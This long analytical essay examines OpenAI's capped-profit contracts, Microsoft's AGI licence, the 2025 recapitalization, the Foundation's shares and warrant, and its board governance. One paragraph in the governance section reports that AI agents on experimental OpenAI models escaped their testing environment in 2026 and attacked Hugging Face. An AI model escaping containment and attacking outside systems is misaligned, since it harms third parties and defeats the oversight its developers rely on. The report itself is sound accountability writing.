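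Microsoft's planners may also have hoped to reach the cap, which would explain why some reporters called it a goal. Nadella did not treat it as likely. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him that he should write "92", "zero" or "negative". Reports that Michigan's stake "is now worth" $2 billion are similarly mistaken, because that was the most its old interest could have paid. In October 2025 OpenAI exchanged such interests for ordinary shares, whose value is not capped.

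Schizer used these figures to argue that the nonprofit had a bad deal. Its target was about 2.2 percent of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. He questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times the nonprofit's. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's expert John Coates, a Harvard law professor, disputed Schizer's view that the nonprofit was treated unfairly and said some of his opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them.

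Schizer's percentage is accurate but leaves out most of what the nonprofit was supposed to get. The nonprofit would have received 2.2 percent if OpenAI had paid out exactly $275 billion, but about 87 percent if it had paid out $2 trillion at the 2023 caps. His criticism of the 20 percent rises is stronger, because they took money from the residual, which was the main reason for a charity to accept such a small fixed claim. The court did not endorse his view of the deal. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

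### Keeping AGI out of Microsoft's license

The cap limited what Microsoft could earn as an investor in OpenAI, but not what it could earn by selling OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from its cloud business, Azure, than from any capped return. The Information estimated that Microsoft's revenue from the partnership was more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to GeekWire, although a Microsoft executive testified that the company's OpenAI-related spending was more than $100 billion.

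A related rule was meant to stop AGI from enriching Microsoft in this way. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI was licensing some of its earlier technology to pay for building AGI, and that it was not obliged to license any particular system.

Suppose OpenAI's board had declared in 2024 that the company had built AGI. Microsoft would have lost access to future models, so it could not have sold the AGI through Azure. OpenAI would have collected the revenue itself, investors would have received their share of the profits up to their caps, and the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. If Microsoft's license had covered AGI, its return as an investor would still have been capped at $92 billion, but it could have made far more by selling the AGI.

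According to Luciano-Adams, Molo said in court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. That is hard to reconcile with GeekWire's account, in which a declaration by the board could still have cut Microsoft off until the October 2025 agreement. GeekWire's account seems more likely, since the companies later renegotiated the clause twice.

The agreement that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 removed most of the effect of the exclusion. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. More importantly, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if they were AGI. According to Fortune, only its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depended on the declaration. That access would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its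 exclusive cloud rights and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off after a declaration of AGI. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI also agreed to limit the total revenue it shares with Microsoft to $38 billion, Reuters reported, citing The Information. This limit applies only to revenue payments and is separate from the old $92 billion cap. Microsoft's profit on its OpenAI shares is now unlimited.

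A fixed date is easier to apply than a dispute about whether AGI exists, and a non-exclusive license may give customers more choice. The public also lost less from dropping the exclusion than it would have in 2019. The exclusion was a strong protection for the public only while the nonprofit owned everything above the caps. Once the caps had gone, any profit that OpenAI kept from Microsoft would have benefited all of OpenAI's shareholders, and the nonprofit held only about a quarter of the shares.

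### Too high to matter, or too low to attract money

Hood was skeptical of the cap from the start, writing to colleagues in 2019 that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk later testified that he had expected a for-profit arm to cap every investor's profits, according to Courthouse News. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether such a company would have kept to its nonprofit agreements, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is".

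Hood's criticism was fair for almost any outcome an investor could have expected in 2019, since a company worth $1 billion rarely becomes worth $100 billion. But OpenAI did within a few years, and by 2026 it was worth more than $800 billion. The original cap therefore turned out to be low enough to matter for first-round investors, even before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Hood's objection is much stronger against the version with 20 percent rises, under which OpenAI could have paid out $1 trillion by 2034 without the nonprofit receiving any of the residual.

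OpenAI's first years offer little support for the opposite complaint, that caps put investors off. Altman told Klein that OpenAI had sought public funding before creating the capped structure and found no interest. Private investors did accept caps. Microsoft committed $13 billion with its return limited to about seven times its investment, and venture capitalists were buying employees' capped interests in 2023.

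Later investors were less willing. A financing led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalization by the end of 2025, according to GeekWire. This condition is evidence of resistance, but it doesn't show how much investors objected to the caps rather than to the unusual legal structure around them. Advisor Perspectives (2025) doubted that SoftBank could make 100 times the $30 billion it was investing, which would be $3 trillion. A cap at that level would hardly have mattered to SoftBank, but any cap it accepted would probably have been much lower.

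The amount of money OpenAI needed was a bigger problem for the design. Each new capped investor could collect returns up to the cap before the nonprofit received its residual. Investors have now put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. If they had all accepted a cap of three times their money, far below anything OpenAI is known to have offered, they could still have collected $540 billion first. A lower cap would have left more of the returns for the public but made it harder to raise capital.

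## The foundation's shares and warrant that replaced the cap

When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, it reportedly promised investors that it would change its structure within two years or repay the money with 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. It made the change a year later. Every dollar of profit above the caps had belonged to the nonprofit, and a charity cannot lawfully sell what it owns for less than it is worth. OpenAI therefore had to compensate the nonprofit for removing the caps, and people still disagree about how much it owed.

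### A year of changing offers

In late 2024, The Information reported the first figure for the foundation's stake, which was at least 25 percent, worth $37.5 billion or more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined that figure in *The Mask Comes Off*. OpenAI's December 2024 plan gave no number. In January 2025, the press put the stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated to be between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

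Then Elon Musk offered the nonprofit $97.4 billion, and its directors refused. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* reports a rumor that Musk expected the refusal and mainly wanted to embarrass the directors, who would then struggle to tell regulators that $40 billion, another figure circulating at the time, was a fair price.

OpenAI's reversal on nonprofit control in May 2025 did not preserve the caps. In the move to ordinary shares, the nonprofit gave up a right to future profits and received shares in return. Altman described the move as "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler", which is hard to accept as a description of the economics.

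The foundation's final stake was 26 percent, almost exactly the figure in the first reports. It was worth far more in dollars because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled, to about $500 billion. The journalist Garrison Lovely had predicted that the nonprofit would get tens of billions. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, he says he was wrong only because the valuation rose.

Microsoft and the two attorneys general could each have blocked the exchange. Microsoft consented in return for its own stake and the new licensing terms. Missing SoftBank's year-end deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*.

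### Who received what

| Holder | Share at closing, 28 October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent, plus the warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27 percent | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47 percent | $235 billion |

Altman reportedly took no shares. The nonprofit's direct stake in the old company was only about 2 percent, according to press reports from 2023, but it also had the right to all returns above the caps. The exchange gave it a stake about 13 times as large, though that comparison overstates its gain because it leaves out the value of that right.

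The Foundation's percentage has since fallen, though its shares are worth more. Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced that a new funding round had lifted the value of the stake to over $180 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* gives the valuation before the new money as $730 billion, which implies that the Foundation then owned between 24.7 and 26 percent. The $122 billion raised in that round would have cut this to about 21 or 22 percent. This is an estimate, because OpenAI's structure page gives only the percentage at closing.

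At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI has been seeking lately, a stake of that size would be worth about $270 billion. OpenAI had earlier hoped for $1.4 trillion, according to trend's *OpenAI verfehlt interne Umsatzziele deutlich*, an Austrian news report. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake would have been worth about $30 billion more.

### How the warrant pays

The Foundation also has a warrant, which OpenAI describes as a right to buy additional shares at a set price. The Foundation gets these shares only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires in October 2040, after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

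The simplest formula that fits this description is:

Payoff = N × max(P − 10 × P₀, 0)

N is the number of shares the warrant covers, P₀ is the share price at closing, and P is the price at expiry. "Max" means the Foundation gets nothing if the price is below ten times P₀.

OpenAI has not published N. The table shows the results for different share prices in 2040 if N equals 10 percent of the shares that existed at closing and OpenAI never issues more shares.

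| Share price compared with closing | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's 26 percent | Warrant payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $2.5 trillion | $650 billion | nothing |
| 10 times | $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | nothing |
| 12 times | $6 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $100 billion |
| 20 times | $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $500 billion |

A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. Issuing shares makes the target harder to reach than the table suggests, because the warrant depends on the share price, not the company's total value. After the funding round of early 2026, a tenfold share price would correspond to a company worth at least $5.8 trillion. The share price has already risen toward the target, however. If OpenAI sells shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, each will cost a little more than twice what it did at closing, and growth of about 12 percent a year until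 2040 would then be enough to reach the target.

OpenAI says the stake and warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI’s success". But Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation at closing. If both kept their original percentages and the warrant were the size assumed here, the Foundation would overtake Microsoft only once OpenAI was worth about $5.6 trillion.

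### The terms that OpenAI has not published

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 gives the best clue to the warrant's size. The Foundation ended that year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the holdings as equity and warrants. So the $26.8 billion is almost certainly an estimate of the warrant's value, not a sum the Foundation could collect now.

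The Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price a right to buy shares later, gives an estimate of how many shares the warrant covers based on this figure. The estimate depends heavily on volatility, which measures how much the share price swings in a typical year. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover shares equal to 22 percent of the company at closing if volatility were 40 percent, between 9 and 10 percent if it were 60 percent, and about 7 percent if it were 80 percent. The Foundation's accountants may have used quite different assumptions, so the 10 percent in the table is only a reasonable guess.

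One press report conflicts with the formula, under which the Foundation would get nothing at a $5 trillion valuation. According to Obsolete, The Information quoted a person involved in the talks who said the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at that valuation. The source may have been speaking loosely, or the Foundation may receive all the shares almost free once the price passes the milestone. In the second case, the same backward calculation gives a payoff of roughly $300 billion to $600 billion at $5 trillion, which matches the report. But that reading is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own description of a right to buy at a set price.

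Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on leaked audited accounts, that OpenAI lost $41.55 billion through changes in the value of investors' old interests and a "warrant liability", but does not say who holds that warrant or on what terms.

The prospectus for OpenAI's stock market listing should eventually show how many new shares the company might owe its largest charitable shareholder, since buyers will want to know. The prospectus is confidential for now, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

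When the exchange closed, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the missing number of shares conspicuous, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the warrant's economics immediately. The number of shares matters most, but other terms could matter too, such as whether the contract adjusts for new share issues and whether the warrant would pay early or become worthless if another company bought OpenAI in 2035.

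The warrant is better than most pledges in one respect. It names a recipient and depends on a share price on a particular date, so nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. But the Foundation would have to insist on payment, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Mowshowitz doubts that the company will ever honor the warrant.

### Comparing the old claim with the new one

Let V be all the money that OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and let K be the most that investors and employees could have collected under the caps. Ignoring its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received V − K under the old contracts, or nothing if V was less than K. It now receives 0.26V plus whatever the warrant pays. Without the warrant, the two are equal when:

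V − K = 0.26V, so V = K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35K

If K is $1 trillion, the nonprofit does better with the shares than with the old contracts if OpenAI pays out less than $1.35 trillion, and worse if it pays out more. A K of $1 trillion is plausible for the early 2030s, because the $275 billion of capped claims from 2023 would have grown to about $985 billion by 2031 if all of it rose by 20 percent a year. The table also gives the result if the total had stayed at $275 billion.

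| OpenAI pays out (V) | Old claim, K = $275 billion | Old claim, K = $1 trillion | New claim: 26 percent, no warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $225 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At $10 trillion, even with the higher K, the nonprofit gets $6.4 trillion less than it would have under the old contracts. The warrant can't make up that gap, because it would return about $500 billion if it covered 10 percent of the shares.

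The foundation therefore traded a large share of the best outcomes for a moderate share of every outcome. Whether that was wise depends on how likely the best outcomes are. Suppose that K is $1 trillion and that OpenAI will pay out either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The old claim was worth more on average if the chance of the larger payout was above 4 percent. A charity could still reasonably prefer the shares, since in this example they guarantee it at least $260 billion, and the first $260 billion would probably do more good than another $260 billion added to several trillion.

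The model does not account for timing, later investors or the value of control. Under the old contracts the nonprofit was paid last, whereas it can now sell shares whenever it finds a buyer. Later investors dilute the Foundation's stake today, but under the old structure they would have added to K. With a stake of 21.5 percent instead of 26 percent, the two claims are equal at 1.27K.

From OpenAI's point of view, the most important omission is that V might depend on the structure. If ordinary shares let OpenAI raise more money and build a bigger business, the nonprofit could be better off owning a smaller share of it. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten, a company is worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and would be worth $100 billion without it. A buyer who offers the nonprofit 40 percent of the restructured company gives it $40 billion for an asset worth $30 billion,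 and everyone gains.

This can happen, but the required growth is sometimes very large. If K is $1 trillion and OpenAI would have paid out $2 trillion under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion. For a 26 percent stake to yield the same amount, OpenAI would have to pay out $3.85 trillion, nearly twice the original total. If OpenAI would have paid out only $1.1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive more from the stake even without any growth.

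### Disagreement about a fair price

In 2024 valuation specialists could not tell whether OpenAI owed the nonprofit closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, according to Transformer. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a program on nonprofit law at UCLA, noted that OpenAI's tax return listed no "controlled entities". She took this to mean that the nonprofit had a right to at most half of future profits, which would have limited the value of its profit rights to $78.5 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time.

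They also disagreed about control. Chan Loui and her colleague Jill Horwitz argued that the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it gave up, including its power over the company. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately. Investors clearly thought control was worth something, because they demanded their money back if the nonprofit kept it. Obsolete reports that Mowshowitz thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the new company. But the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so it sold less control than these arguments assumed.

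Zvi Mowshowitz gives the harshest verdict on the final terms in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He estimates that the public lost more than $250 billion and thinks a case can be made for over $500 billion.

Those figures are too high for the $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit received $130 billion in shares, so to lose $250 billion it would have needed rights worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company. To lose $500 billion, it would have needed rights worth more than the whole company. The estimate makes more sense at the $1 trillion valuation that Mowshowitz mentions for a future stock market listing. The financial columnist Matt Levine had estimated the capped claims at about $272 billion. Subtracting that from $1 trillion leaves $728 billion for the nonprofit, compared with $260 billion for a 26 percent stake, a loss of $468 billion.

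Levine's figure of $272 billion is close to the $275 billion revealed at Musk's trial, but it was probably too low by October 2025 because it leaves out the annual rises and the investors who joined later. Mowshowitz also thinks it is low. If the capped claims had grown to $740 billion, the same subtraction would leave the nonprofit with $260 billion, and it would have lost nothing.

A calculation that accounts for uncertainty, as simple subtraction does not, favors the critics. A valuation is roughly an average over good and bad futures. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $2 trillion or nothing, for an average of $1 trillion. Under the old contracts, the nonprofit would receive what remained after $740 billion in capped claims, which is $1.26 trillion in the good future and nothing in the bad one, an average of $630 billion. A 26 percent stake would average $260 billion. At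 a given valuation, the old claim was worth more the more uncertain OpenAI's future was, and that future was more uncertain than most companies' futures have been.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that the nonprofit gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to. It suggests that OpenAI may be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". The complaint about the exchange is fair if the Midas Project is right about what the old claim was worth, but it is odd to describe a charity that turned modest donations into $130 billion that way. Mowshowitz concedes that the nonprofit's performance looks better over its whole life.

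Not For Private Gain proposes a more useful test, which is to compare the value of the shares and warrant with the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, using the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. The coalition would be pleased with the deal if the two matched, but it thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI could answer by publishing the old caps and the projections. Based on public information, it seems more likely than not that the nonprofit gave up more than it received, at least on average across possible futures, but the loss could be anywhere from trivial to enormous.

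### The $30.9 trillion scenario

The largest estimates of the loss start from the work of Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who used standard economic models to value AGI at between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Obsolete applies Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share and values the company at $30.9 trillion. Even if the capped payouts had totaled $1 trillion, the old contracts would have given the nonprofit the remaining $29.9 trillion, while a 26 percent stake would give it about $8 trillion.

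Mowshowitz agrees that the public lost a fortune but calls this calculation "deeply silly". It assumes that OpenAI has succeeded completely, but nobody knew whether it would when the exchange took place. Investors at the time valued the whole company at $500 billion. If we ignore the time they would have to wait, that valuation implies at most a 1.6 percent chance of a $30.9 trillion outcome, and the chance is that high only if OpenAI would be worthless in every other case.

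Even if the chance of that outcome was only half a percent, the old claim on it was worth about $150 billion on average, more than the Foundation's entire stake at closing. At the same odds, the new claim on it was worth about $40 billion.

OpenAI designed the caps for this scenario, so it would also be strange for the company to dismiss it as fantasy. Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could reach, and that one group of investors should not have that. Lovely quotes the remark for this reason. A cap that matters only in an extreme future is easy to promise, but the promise is worth keeping because that future might arrive.

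### The case for the exchange

OpenAI's best argument for replacing the cap is that the nonprofit can get money sooner. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and its old claim would have paid nothing until investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars. If AGI is close, money that arrives afterward may come too late to speed up cures for diseases or help society prepare. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said at a company event two days after the closing that "great things can start happening much sooner" (*Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*).

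The Foundation can't spend its shares on research until it sells them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Chan Loui on its podcast before the exchange, summarized her view as a warning that the nonprofit needed a large and steady stream of cash, not just equity locked up for years. Still, the Foundation is far better off than before. Selling 1 percent of its shares at their end-of-2025 value would raise about $1.4 billion, a hundred times what it had at the start of that year.

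The need for early money does not fully justify giving up the whole residual. The nonprofit could have traded part of it for shares and kept the rest, such as everything above $5 trillion. Investors would not have paid much for that upper part in 2025 if they believed the scenario was a fantasy.

OpenAI also argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. In a letter to California's attorney general, it said that many potential investors had declined to invest in recent rounds. But according to Obsolete, OpenAI blamed nonprofit governance in the letter, and the nonprofit has kept formal control. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, objected that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit fundraising. He is right about the first-round cap but overlooks the lower caps that later investors had to accept.

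Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that even if new investors insisted on uncapped shares, OpenAI could have sold them such shares and kept the old caps for everyone who had already agreed to them. Instead, early investors got unlimited returns on money they had put in on capped terms. But Microsoft could refuse its consent, and recent investors might have been able to demand $26.6 billion back. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for a refund when the company was worth $500 billion. That seems right, but Microsoft would still have had a veto.

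Altman argued that the caps no longer suited a world with many AGI efforts. But if competition keeps profits modest, investors would have had little reason to want the caps removed, because they would rarely have limited anyone's returns. Lovely concludes that investors saw a real chance of reaching the caps. This is persuasive, though some investors may have just disliked a contract they found hard to value.

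The review by the attorneys general gives the exchange some support. They negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year and could have gone to court, but did not object to the Foundation's stake. The nonprofit's directors also had advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. In the California memorandum, the directors represented that the exchange was fair and that they had disclosed everything relevant.

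A decision not to sue is weaker evidence that the price was right than an explicit finding would be. Attorneys general generally avoid second-guessing a charity's board unless the case is clear, as Astral Codex Ten explains, and here the range of defensible values was very wide. Horwitz had warned in 2024 that with sums this large "the law has a way of getting weak". If the directors hid information, California can hold them to their statement that the deal was fair, but outsiders cannot use that statement to check the price.

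### Whether the warrant rewards speed

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to hurry. If OpenAI must grow tenfold within 15 years, a Foundation committee deciding whether to halt a dangerous model might consider what the delay would cost. The coalition says OpenAI can reach the target at any time in that period, but OpenAI's narrower description refers to the share price at expiration. On that reading, the warrant pays in full even if OpenAI doesn't reach the target until 2039, as long as it stays there, and pays nothing if the company grows tenfold by 2030 and then collapses.

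A six-month pause in 2027 would probably cost the Foundation little, provided OpenAI recovered by 2040, but a long pause in the late 2030s could cost it the entire payoff. The risk from a long pause would be greater if the warrant pays nothing below the milestone and the full amount once it is reached, as The Information's report may imply, because a small change in price near the threshold could then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

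The warrant also encourages risk, because it is worthless to the Foundation whether the share price ends at nine times the closing price or at zero. The 26 percent stake discourages risk, since a disaster would wipe out its value. At twelve times the closing price, the stake would be worth about 15 times as much as a warrant for 10 percent of the shares.

The old contracts had the same problem, arguably in a worse form. The nonprofit gained only from very large successes under those contracts too, and the annual rises in the caps would have penalized delay. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's safety committee must ignore financial implications and market timing. The rule's effectiveness depends on who sits on the committee and who can overrule it.

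## Who controls OpenAI and who can enforce its mission

The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a fifth of OpenAI Group's shares, but it appoints all of the company's directors. Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation when the recapitalization closed, and it appoints none. The right to choose OpenAI's directors therefore doesn't depend on how many shares an owner holds. That right is also a weaker power than making the company's decisions.

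### Shares, board seats and decisions

Only the Foundation holds Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, or it could give up the Class N stock and keep its financial stake. Under the memorandum that the Foundation signed with the California Attorney General (2025), its own directors decide whether to give up the Class N stock. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control, so they would have to give the state 21 days' notice. But the state has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop them.

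Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit had the right to manage the business itself. Not For Private Gain calls this "management-level" control and considers the new arrangement a significant downgrade. The company's directors and executives now decide what to build, whom to sell it to and at what price. Outside safety and security, the company needs the Foundation's written approval only for a short list of decisions:

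- changing the mission in its certificate, or its corporate governance guidelines
- selling the company or its material assets
- creating more Class N stock or, with an exception for one class of shares, other stock that votes on the election of directors
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

The list does not include prices or dividends. It also omits sales of ordinary shares that carry no vote on appointing directors, so the company can dilute the Foundation's stake without its approval. The Foundation's remedy would be to replace the directors responsible.

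Other shareholders also have some power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The company now appears to have nine directors, so these shareholders could remove at most three in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Other shareholders would struggle to win a vote to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote, they would have needed 90 percent of the shares the Foundation didn't own at closing. That would have required Microsoft's votes, because everyone else held only 47 percent of all shares. If later funding has cut the Foundation's stake to 21.5 percent, they now need about 85 percent of the other shares. If the Foundation sold shares to pay for grants until it held 5 percent,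 they would need only about 70 percent. The Foundation therefore loses some of its control over the board whenever it sells shares to fund grants.

Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use this power against directors who seem too attached to the mission. That looks unlikely for now, but the possibility alone might make a director more cautious.

It has also become harder to fire the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, of the bylaws adopted in October 2025. The bylaws require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for removal. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, as when it dismissed Altman in 2023. With eight non-employee directors, six would now have to agree, so three could block the decision. The Foundation could in principle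 replace those three on the company's board, but they would also be members of its own board.

The Foundation's special powers may also have been meant to fend off Musk's takeover bid. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for that purpose. The coalition argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. That warning is fair, but the arrangement still benefits the public because a hostile buyer can't simply acquire OpenAI and delete its mission.

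### What California and Delaware required

California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents, which overlap heavily. California's main terms fall into four groups.

| Subject | Main terms of the California memorandum |
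|---|---|
| Safety | Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must continue its measures to reduce risks to teenagers. |
| Control | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and must approve certain changes. Most of the company's directors must be independent. A second Foundation director must stay off the company's board. |
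| Reporting | The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and some Foundation directors twice a year. |
| Distribution | There is no required share of profits, payment, price or spending deadline. The company must provide the Foundation with services and resources free of charge. |

The strongest terms concern safety, where the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If fixing a security flaw would delay a model by three months and cost $5 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore the lost sales. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order such a delay, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.

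The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more data, according to Not For Private Gain. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why. A board document from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company set out the committee's powers, but OpenAI has published neither.

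A rule that only the mission counts also leaves directors to decide how much risk the mission allows. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because the mission doesn't explicitly mention it. The certificate's special rule for safety decisions partly addresses this problem. But OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly can make the world safer, and a director who believed that could approve a risky launch without considering profit.

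The arrangement faced a serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed similar tests three days later. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier problems. The coalition found no public evidence that the committee, which consists of part-time directors, had any dedicated staff.

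No clause in the memorandum fixes how OpenAI shares its gains. The closest one requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, products, AI models and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

That could be worth a great deal. Suppose the Foundation wanted to put an AI medical assistant in every clinic in Malawi. If the clause is read generously, the Foundation could require the company to supply the models and engineers for free. A narrower reading would cover only the support the Foundation needs for its own operations, which would exclude a free service for millions of patients. The wording could support either reading, and the detailed agreement between the Foundation and the company would probably settle the question.

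Delaware's conditions don't fill the gap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Jennings' three aims as putting the safety mission first, preserving the nonprofit's control, and treating the nonprofit fairly in money and access to technology. Delaware's list is firmer than the California text on one point, because it describes the company as "using" the charter's principles to carry out the mission. This wording supports the view that OpenAI has to follow the charter as well as publish it.

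Both attorneys general protected the nonprofit's assets and left its directors to decide how the public would benefit. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions ensured that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". State lawyers had no obvious formula for dividing the proceeds of AGI, and charities normally choose their own projects. But the charitable assets are only the Foundation's part of OpenAI, and neither state placed a similar restriction on the money that goes to the other shareholders.

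### The same people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together. This argument has some merit, since a separate board of outsiders might know too little about the company to supervise it and could find out about a dangerous model only after its release.

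The drawback is that these nine people owe different duties on each board. If the Foundation asked the company for $3 billion of free computing a year, they would in effect be negotiating with themselves. They would owe loyalty to the mission when making the request, but when considering it as company directors they would also have to weigh the interests of shareholders, who would bear the cost.

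Under the memorandum, directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training can help directors remember which duty applies, but it can't give the Foundation an independent negotiator. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose how directors have handled actual conflicts and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

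The requirement for independent directors doesn't solve this problem, because it concerns independence from the company's management, which a director can have while serving on both boards. The company's board also decides who counts as independent. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website.

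Some directors also have private interests in OpenAI's suppliers and partners. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, about two months after the memorandum. The report card also says that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that Taylor runs one of its partner companies, Sierra. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation. Separating the two boards would not remove these conflicts, which could affect Altman's judgment on either board.

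### The second director and the first annual report

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation met this requirement on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who until 2021 led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

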